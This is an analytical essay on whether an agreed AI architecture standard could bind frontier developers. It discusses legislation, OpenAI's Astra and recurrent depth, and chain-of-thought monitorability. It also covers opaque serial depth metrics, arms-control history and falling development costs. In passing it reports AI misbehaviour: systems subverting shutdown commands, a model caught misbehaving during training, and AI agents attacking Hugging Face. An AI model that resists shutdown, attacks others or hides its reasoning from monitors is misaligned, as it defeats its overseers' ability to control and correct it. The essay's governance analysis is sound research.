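Several bills would give the government new powers over developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. It would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the government's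 standards agency to work out how to identify, track and control AI agents. It is the closest of the three to a technical standard, but developers could still choose how to build their agents.

Sanders has also tried to limit the supply of computing. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This would make computing scarcer for everyone, including companies that used a safer design, so it would do little to reward safer designs.

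Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much closer to the treaty. It lists "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence. Sanders's office said the bill would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

The bill would make F enormous for an American company. A company worth $300 billion with a 5% chance of being caught and shut down would face an expected loss of $15 billion, not counting prison sentences for the people involved. A foreign government would face no such threat. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements with other countries and use measures such as export controls. If those failed, American companies would hold back while the state with $50 billion to gain continued development.

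Amodei wants to slow AI development without banning it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called in June for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November plan goes further and would require companies to assess the risks of training and using a model internally, not just of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could also block training or use of a model if its abilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

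Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. According to InfoCom, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei does not think voluntary promises are enough, because one company could endanger the public by breaking them.

His plan would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, since a company that fell behind on safety might have to stop, but no reason to use a particular architecture. The 60- to 90-day wait, for instance, would be the same for a model with readable reasoning as for one that reasoned without writing anything down. A company could choose the most profitable design that passed the tests.

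Critics in Congress want tougher measures. In response to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI, as well as criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. Casar responded to the November plan by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

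Legislators could add an agreed architecture to either approach. The agency that Sanders and Casar want could approve one design and keep the pause for all others, or the government could waive Amodei's waiting period for companies that used the design. Neither plan includes such a provision, and someone else would have to choose the design under either one.

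## What happened when AI developers shared an informal limit on architecture?

Until 2026, leading AI models did their long reasoning in readable text, and researchers at rival companies publicly asked developers to preserve this. Their shared position was the closest the industry had come to an agreed architecture. In September 2026, a news report suggested that OpenAI had started to move away from readable reasoning with a new model called Astra.

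### Why leading models reasoned in text

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in a leading model, before it produces the next word. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that models used to get stuck on problems that needed more processing than this. From 2024, developers overcame this limit by having models write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, much as people do long division on paper.

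Companies did this to make their models more capable, but it also let people read much of the reasoning. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the notes are not a complete record of what happens inside a model. Even so, OpenAI said in 2025 that reading them had helped it catch misbehaviour in a model it was training.

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that this advantage might be fragile. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Fortune (2025) counted 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

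This amounted to an informal limit because the leading companies already used similar designs, and prominent people at several of them had publicly said that readable reasoning was worth protecting. A company that gave up readable reasoning could expect criticism from its own field. Some researchers went further than the paper and thought no company should ever give up any of this visibility for better performance.

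But the limit was never binding. The paper asked developers to "consider" the effects of their decisions, so a company could consider them and go ahead anyway. It set no maximum for hidden reasoning and created no inspectors or penalties. Constantin reports that under the European Union's code of practice, companies file the kind of report the paper requested with the EU's AI Office, but a company can report a change without having to reverse it.

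Companies had also given up very little by keeping to the limit. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which the research group Aether posted before Astra, lists several commercial reasons to keep reasoning in text. Models can learn from a huge supply of human writing, and developers and customers can find mistakes by reading the reasoning. Nobody had yet made hidden reasoning work well in a large model.

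The same post explains why companies might want to abandon the limit. A model that chooses one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on only about 17 bits of information, whereas its internal state at that moment consists of thousands of numbers. If hidden reasoning became much more capable, according to the post, companies would be unlikely to accept weaker models for long just to keep the reasoning readable.

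### How recurrent depth saves money

Recurrent depth lets a model use the same layers several times before it produces any output. In Alexander's example, data normally pass through each of a model's four layers once. With recurrent depth, the data could go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which gives eight steps of computation from four layers.

The developer gets the extra processing without storing and training four more layers. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares this to a factory where a few workstations handle each product repeatedly, instead of a long assembly line where each workstation handles it once. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and it may also need fewer notes. If a problem takes 1,200 consecutive rounds of processing, a model that does 100 rounds at a time needs 12 turns, while one that does 200 needs six.

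The extra loops still use computing power, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more processing per word and more words. Repeating a layer also adds no new knowledge. At Alexander's request, the AI model Fable estimated that doubling a model's depth by looping would gain 0.03 of a generation, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Doubling the number of real layers would gain about 0.25. These figures are guesses, not measurements, but they suggest a company might adopt looping for a fairly modest improvement.

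In the extreme case, a model would keep looping until it had solved the whole problem and then write only the answer. Researchers call this hidden reasoning "neuralese". Alexander says developers cannot yet train models to do it well, partly because models learn to reason from human writing. The recurrent depth reported for Astra is a much smaller change.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what others reported

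On 1 September 2026, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the publication that OpenAI was using recurrent depth. The technique improved the model's performance but meant that less of its thinking would be visible.

Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring models' reasoning. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, which implies that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. He promised more details later. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's news site, Transformer, asked for more information, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports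 that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model's monitorability "has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It called preserving readable reasoning a core goal of the company's research, but did not mention recurrent depth. OpenAI also said that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

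OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor, and Pachocki has given a rough figure for its depth. The claim that looping provides some of that depth comes from The Information's source and from what OpenAI's researchers said in response. Nobody outside the company has shown that looping made Astra harder to monitor. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

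Pachocki argued that monitoring would become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. A later study he co-authored, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supports him. It found that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and concluded that they will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. But it also found that some architectural changes have a similar effect. So a company would probably lose some ability to monitor its models even if it kept its architecture fixed, and could lose more by changing the architecture.

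### Had OpenAI crossed a line?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on models' written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

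Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and using more of it, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all. Olson compares this to an arms race, in which each country builds weapons because it fears falling behind. She also suggests that OpenAI had a financial motive, since it was preparing to go public at a valuation of about $1 trillion.

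Alexander sets out the case for OpenAI, which is that looping is only another way to add layers. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody accused OpenAI of breaking a norm when it doubled the number. An ordinary model with 180 layers could also do as much hidden processing as a looped model of the same depth. On this view, what matters is how much processing a model can do before it has to write something.

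The two sides disagree partly because nobody had said exactly what the limit was. Adler's red line makes sense if the limit forbade any weakening of readable reasoning to improve performance, but a numerical limit could give a different answer. *13 Arguments* defines neuralese as more than 10,000 major operations in a row without readable text, and estimates that the deepest open model of its time performed 470. Running all of that model's layers twice would take 940, still far below the threshold.

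No company had promised to avoid recurrent depth, so OpenAI broke no agreement. The episode is decent evidence that a shared preference will not stop a leading company from trying a cheaper design. But OpenAI faced no fine like the one in the leaving rule, and development outside the limit may even have cost less than development inside it. We can therefore infer little from this about how OpenAI would have behaved if it had faced inspections and a $10 billion penalty.

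The norm may still have had some effect. OpenAI reportedly restricted its use of looping, published the decline in monitorability and felt the need to defend itself. It might have done less without pressure from the field, but it might also have restricted looping simply because more loops were not worth the computing power, as Alexander's account suggests. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

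The informal limit is also an imperfect test of the strategy as a whole, because the researchers wanted to keep AI easier to supervise, not to limit its capabilities. Even if every company had kept its models' reasoning readable, one of them could still have built a superintelligence.

### What companies and governments did next

Over the next three months, AI companies and the US government made many promises about safety, but none of the main ones restricted architecture. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly supported his call, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that antitrust authorities might not allow companies to coordinate their pace.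 Anthropic later announced that it was delaying training of its next model. The delay will last until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers state only their belief that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The accord does not legally compel them to do anything, and it does not change their commercial incentives. The firmest promise is for the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could in principle include a limit on architecture.

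The White House has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company had kept its promises, but the announced milestones do not restrict how developers' models reason.

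Sanders and Casar's bill, if passed, would require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system, so officials could refuse a model whose reasoning nobody could read. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter make a legal case that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

Pachocki proposed a common limit on 22 November, and Altman endorsed it. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared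 below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70.

This would limit how capable a model could become without restricting its design. It would be hard to apply because laboratories use different data and because written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Do Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. By 23 November, Infobae had found no signed agreement and no public response from other laboratories.

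### Limit the design or require a result?

Researchers were already arguing about what form a commitment should take before the news about Astra. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed that a company commit to using a new model internally only if its monitoring could still catch serious sabotage. The company could choose any architecture. If a model didn't meet this requirement, the company could either improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

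Hubinger hoped that people who disagreed about the value of readable reasoning could all accept this. It would give those who expect better tools to soon make a model's internal calculations understandable a chance to prove it, while assuring doubters that the model had to stay out of use until the tools worked. He suggested beginning with a joint statement from the laboratories or a request for legislation.

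Another participant preferred a promise never to train models that reason in neuralese. By the time a company can measure the result, its staff have spent months building the model and badly want to use it. They would argue about whether the evidence was good enough, and the company would probably decide to release the model.

A rule about architecture applies before training, when a company loses least by giving up a design. Suppose a new design would save a company $200 million a year, and training a replacement model would cost $1 billion. If the company gave up the design before training, it would lose only the expected savings. After training, it would also have to spend $1 billion on a replacement and wait for it while its rivals moved ahead.

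Hubinger replied that it would be easier to remove a design from the next model once there was clear evidence against it. People rarely give up something valuable because of a harm that nobody has demonstrated. The other participant feared that the evidence would arrive too late. A new architecture might make little difference at first but cause hidden reasoning to improve faster with each generation. The company could take several generations to notice, and by then it might depend on the design. Premise 1 relies on the same argument for acting early, applied here to a choice that developers are making now.

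The same participant suggested combining a limit on architecture with a separate commitment on monitoring. That seems sensible, since OpenAI's study suggests monitoring can get harder even without a new architecture. But a limit on architecture needs a definition. One commenter thought neuralese was too vague a concept for anyone to enforce rules on it consistently, while another thought the most worrying designs could be described mathematically.

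### Opaque serial depth

A definition of that kind already existed. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable step. They calculated upper limits on this depth for the company's Gemma 3 models and released a program that can do the same for other neural networks. They also found that models that use only some of their parts for each word probably have less opaque serial depth than models that use all of them.

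"Serial" means that each operation has to wait for the one before. For example, a computer can add 8,192 numbers in 13 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This takes thousands of additions, but its serial depth is only 13.

Redwood Research developed the idea into a more precise measure. It counts a step as readable if the model writes ordinary text, code or similar material of a kind that it first learned to imitate from human work. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

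layers × (4 log₂ *w* + log₂ *n* + 17)

where *w* is the number of values that represent each piece of text inside the model, *n* is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 pieces, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. If the model runs all its layers twice before writing, its depth is 17,200. If it goes through them 1,000 times, its depth is 8.6 million.

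Judging by these numbers, a limit could separate modest looping from long hidden reasoning. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any private one had more than twice that. A ceiling of 34,000 would let the model in the example run its layers three times but not four. An ordinary 300-layer model would have the same depth as the example model looped three times, so the rule would treat them equally. This answers Alexander's complaint about singling out recurrence.

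Even modest looping could use up much of the extra depth such a limit allows. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and Redwood Research estimates that doubling it through looping would equal years of ordinary growth. Pachocki's assurance about GPT-4 could therefore be accurate even if the change it describes is considerable.

The depth is useful for an agreement mainly because a company can calculate it before training, from the model's design and planned use. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outsiders could verify the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies would report the depth of powerful internal prototypes as well as released models, partly because a design is easier to abandon early in research.

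The measure assigns a high depth to DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of long chains of very small calculations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition. The measure also leaves out most later training, so a model's written reasoning could become hard to understand while its official depth stayed the same. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report depth alongside direct evidence about monitoring. It asks them to publish a policy on how they will trade performance against readability, but does not propose a maximum depth.

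## Can any standard bind developers who expect to gain by leaving it?

Premise 4 is that the cost barrier can last longer than developers' temptation to leave the standard, even though AI gets cheaper to build and rivals keep looking for an advantage.

### Can foresight steer a technology?

History offers few examples of people deliberately setting the long-term course of a technology. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, doubts that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to make industrialisation turn out well for people today. Electricity and steel also changed the world, but it is hard to think of anything their early developers could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. Garfinkel also finds very few choices of any kind that stayed in place for centuries, and the clearest examples are religious.

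People who discussed the talk online in 2019 suggested that developers mostly do what benefits them most at the time, and that only a strong outside force, such as a determined government or a cultural taboo, can change that. The group looked for lock-in within AI research and found only weak cases. Most researchers write in Python, for example, although a stricter language such as OCaml would catch more errors. Even with hindsight, nobody in the group could say how anyone might have steered the field towards OCaml. Researchers had also grown used to one way of training AI agents, but they would probably drop it if a leading laboratory clearly demonstrated a better one.

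This is a serious problem for a standard that relies on habit and convenience. It is less serious for one with legal force, because Garfinkel was asking what individuals could do that would have effects for generations. Governments have more power than individuals, and an agreed architecture might be worthwhile even if it held for only 20 years. The best examples of lasting choices in the 2019 discussion included the US Constitution and the Bretton Woods agreement on international money, both backed by governments. Garfinkel also did not consider his doubts decisive.

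### Leaders and followers

Standards usually help followers catch up with leaders. As Cihon explained in his 2022 comment, the most advanced developers work out good practices, and a standard then spreads them to everyone else. Similarly, a building code makes careless builders do what careful ones already do, but it seldom stops the best builders from trying something new. But an agreed architecture would have to restrain the leaders, since they are closest to building superintelligence.

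Leaders also have more to gain by leaving, so a cost that deters companies unlikely to succeed may not deter the leaders. Suppose the first developer to build superintelligence would make $100 billion from it, and leaving the agreed architecture costs $9 billion. A company with a 5% chance of being first can expect to make $5 billion, so it stays, while a company with a 50% chance can expect to make $50 billion, so it leaves.

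Cihon thought the difficulty could be overcome. He suggested a separate standards body for AI safety, with members already concerned about alignment. Such a body might write a stricter standard, but a leading company could decline to join.

Professional pressure has a similar weakness. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety measures for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The scientists had paused their research before the conference, but they always meant to resume it and were the people most determined to end the pause. A later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that professional norms work when experts agree and the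 stakes are modest, but not when an invention could make a company extremely rich or shift the balance of power between countries. OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth in Astra fits this pattern.

Governments can put more pressure on developers than colleagues can. Companies cannot ignore the law as easily as states can break treaties, and even a government that lags behind in AI can fine a large technology company billions of dollars. A leading country can also impose its standards on others. The United States, for example, refuses entry to airlines that do not meet its safety standards, and this policy has influenced aviation rules around the world. If the American and Chinese governments both enforced an agreed architecture, they could bind most of today's leading developers.

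But a government may exempt itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that national rules on dangerous research often make exceptions for defence, and that a country may relax its rules if cutting corners could help it in a race. National laws could therefore bind companies fairly well while leaving states free to build superintelligence themselves.

### Have great powers given up a decisive weapon?

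Emery-Xu and colleagues list the international arms control treaties signed since the mid-19th century. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The Biological Weapons Convention seems to be weak evidence that a standard can bind countries that expect to gain by leaving it. The major powers agreed not to develop or stockpile an entire class of weapons, but those weapons could also harm the side that used them, and countries with nuclear weapons already had a better deterrent. The convention had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

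The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned deploying nuclear weapons in space but not developing them, and by then the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance at the time, and the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look practical.

Superintelligence would be a much harder case if governments expected it to win wars. The threat of retaliation, which often keeps countries from breaking agreements, might also fail, because a country that built superintelligence in secret could become too powerful to punish.

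A supporter of the agreed architecture could reply that members would have a substitute for superintelligence: limited AI systems that design equipment, analyse intelligence and defend computer networks. This helps only if governments think limited AI is nearly as useful, but superintelligence by definition would far outperform it at almost everything.

The danger superintelligence poses to its owner is a better reason to expect restraint. Aguirre argues that nobody could control it. If so, it would resemble a biological weapon that might infect the side that used it, and governments would have less reason to want it. But they would have to believe the warning, and Trump, for one, has dismissed it. The Soviet violations show that a state may keep working on a weapon that others consider too dangerous to be useful.

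Restraint is also easier when a bigger arsenal adds little. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, another warhead was worth relatively little to either, so they could limit deployed warheads under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START). Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar future for AI, in which developers learn to make one class of systems safe and have little reason to build anything else because the gain would be modest. Supporters of an agreed architecture want something close to this. But nobody knows whether the gains from more powerful AI will level off before superintelligence or keep growing.

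START is also a precedent for inspections. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that the two superpowers accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders might accept similar monitoring for AI if they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe, though Barnett considers this unlikely today.

Great powers have been better at keeping weapons from other countries than at limiting their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a few states keep nuclear weapons while most others gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Historians cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States gave preventing the spread of nuclear weapons about the same priority as rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. A similar arrangement could stop smaller countries from building superintelligence, but it would leave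 the great powers free to build it.

Even successful controls may weaken as people stop worrying. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports of sensitive technology through a strict committee called CoCom. After the Cold War, they replaced it with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. An agreed architecture could weaken in the same way. If it prevented every disaster, voters and companies might start to question its cost.

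### How quickly would the barrier shrink?

If the barrier to leaving the agreed architecture is extra development cost, it shrinks as AI gets cheaper to develop. Suppose a project costs $5 billion inside the architecture and $15 billion outside it, a difference of $10 billion. If better methods cut the cost of a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after 4.2 years the project costs about $50 million inside and $150 million outside, and the difference has fallen to about $100 million.

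The outside developer still pays three times as much, so the relative barrier has not changed. This would continue to discourage a company that sells ordinary software, since its rivals could charge less. It would do little to stop a state that wanted a particular capability at almost any price. A state with a secret $1 billion budget could not afford the outside project at first, but could after about two and a half years.

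Progress may be much faster than threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which all imply that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three or four a year. But in February 2026 Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI put the figure at about ten after allowing for improvements in post-training, with an 80% chance that it was between two and 50 (*The least understood driver of AI progress*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty discussed earlier, has an even higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compared the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing, and found that the computing required halved about every two months.

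| Yearly fall in the cost of a given capability | Time for a $10 billion barrier to fall to $100 million |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

These times assume that development costs fall as quickly as the computing requirement, and that governments do nothing to restore the barrier. Ho's figure is a best guess based on several studies, whose estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Developers often keep their training budgets secret, and the tests researchers use to compare models soon become too easy. Even so, two years is a better planning assumption than 4.2 years.

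The best reason to expect slower progress under an agreement is that some methods save more computing at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older type of network when both were very small, and 26 times less when the experiments used 30 times as much computing. A small secret project might therefore gain less from new methods than a large one. If governments also stopped training runs from getting bigger, much of the measured progress might stop too.

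Slowing research could gain more time than a freeze on the size of training runs would on its own. Suppose superintelligence would take 10,000 times as much computing as today's largest training run, using today's methods. The computing in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued while methods became ten times as efficient each year, developers would reach superintelligence in about 2.4 years. If an agreement froze the size of training runs, it would take four years with methods improving at the same rate, or 8.4 years if the freeze also slowed their improvement to threefold a year.

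However, the study experimented on very small models and extrapolated the results to models with about 100,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, and Ho thinks better data is probably the reason. Such improvements could continue under a freeze. An outside developer might also use distillation to copy a member's model. In an early demonstration, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing.

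Cheaper computing weakens fines because a cheaper project is easier to hide. In the earlier example, the expected penalty would stay at $5 billion if the project's cost fell from $15 billion to $150 million and the chance of being caught stayed at 50%. But if that chance fell to 5%, the expected penalty would be only $500 million, and the government would have to raise the fine from $10 billion to $100 billion to restore it. Barnett warns that if a dangerous model could eventually be trained on a single consumer graphics chip, controls on computing would probably become unworkable.

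The barrier would also have to work every time. A developer needs a huge number of chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The files for the best openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. If one outside developer built a dangerous model and somebody copied it, others could use it without paying to develop it. Even if the developer agreed to delete the model, nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

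### AI that makes leaving cheaper

Coding agents could make it easier to leave an agreed architecture by doing some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Suppose moving to a forbidden design involves 1,000 tasks of three hours each. At the March success rate, people would have to do 770 of them, taking 2,310 hours. At the October rate, they would have to do 540, taking 1,620 hours. They would also have to check the agents' work, so the real saving would be smaller. That saving is useful, but far less than a tenfold reduction in work.

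OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still have poor research judgment, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

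AI is already good at making existing methods run faster. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 an AI system improved one of the programs that AlphaFold runs on graphics chips, beating the best human versions by more than 15%. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of running the company's models by 20%. An outside developer could use similar help to adapt its software to whatever chips it could get.

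People still produce most of the new ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited all their ideas to people. Infobae reports these details in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) and quotes a researcher who has no confidence that people will keep this advantage for long.

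Tests of open-ended research support the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are not many, and AI has done far better where a computer or an expert can clearly check the answer. The Tribune reported in September that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, a question about the mathematics of flowing liquids and gases.

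The most immediate threat to the standard is that AI agents will reduce the work of switching to a forbidden design. If researchers have already described the design, as they have with recurrent depth, a developer mostly needs engineering to use it, and agents can increasingly do that. Finding an entirely new route to superintelligence still depends on human ideas, though that may soon change.

If AI systems learn to do all of AI research, costs could fall much faster, because the systems would find better methods and use them to build systems that are better at research. Whether this process speeds up or fades away depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. Ho reports that some existing estimates imply it would speed up and others imply it would fade. If it did speed up, even a barrier that governments raised every year might soon be too low.

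Other limits might slow this process. Agents need computing power to run experiments, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects computing power could become a bigger constraint as others ease. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could make limited progress if their work is hard to divide and recombine. A small team of people has the same problem when everyone must wait for the result of one experiment.

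Agents could also help members of the agreement improve the permitted design and look for cheating. Their heavy use of computing might even make cheating easier to spot. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, a team of 100 would use about $88 million worth a year. A cloud company could notice a customer that large and cut it off, but a state that ran its own copy of a capable model in its own data centre would be much harder to stop.

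### Naming what the rule forbids

A rule about design must define the designs it forbids, and a future design may not fit any definition written today. If the rule bans a particular arrangement of layers, developers can look for another that does the same job. If it limits the computing used in training, they can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer after training. Barnett gives this as an example of how progress could weaken such limits.

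Even a precise numerical limit goes out of date. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, a model at the upper limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ operations, would need only 10²² in two years, so anyone could train it without asking permission. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and officials could also lower the limits. But after another two years, the same model would need only 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day. Officials would then have to monitor individual chips instead of data centres.

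A law could instead ban any system that is dangerous enough, whatever its design. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers AI that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build such a system, or be modified to do either. A definition this broad would still apply if a developer changed the design. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so officials might discover that a model is illegal only after it exists.

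Another possibility is to let an expert body revise the rules as technology changes. It could keep a list of forbidden designs or, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a list of permitted ones. A list of permitted designs is safer, especially when members disagree, because a new design stays illegal until the body approves it. If new designs were legal until the body agreed to ban them, a country that wanted to use one would only have to delay the vote. However, a list of permitted designs would also keep out useful designs whenever members could not agree.

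A revisable rule can still become outdated. If methods improve tenfold a year and the body takes two years to change a limit, the old limit will be 100 times too high when the new one takes effect. The members could agree in advance that the limit would fall tenfold every year unless they voted to change it. This would lower the limit even when they could not agree, but the limit would be too strict if progress slowed and too lax if it sped up.

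More detailed rules are also harder to enforce. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that inspectors will discover violations sooner if an agreement bans an obvious category, such as all computing above a certain scale, than if it tries to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American report on atomic energy, similarly argued that disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable would doom an inspection system, so it recommended international ownership of the most important materials instead. The plan failed, and it does not prove that international ownership would have worked.

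Politics could also make an expert body less useful over time. International institutions often reflect the balance of power at the time they were created, and members may stop respecting them when it changes. A country with a new kind of AI might refuse to let a committee dominated by its rivals decide whether the design was legal. An agreed architecture would probably work best with a short list of permitted designs, a simple limit on total computing, and a body that can revise both quickly.

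### When could a standard hold?

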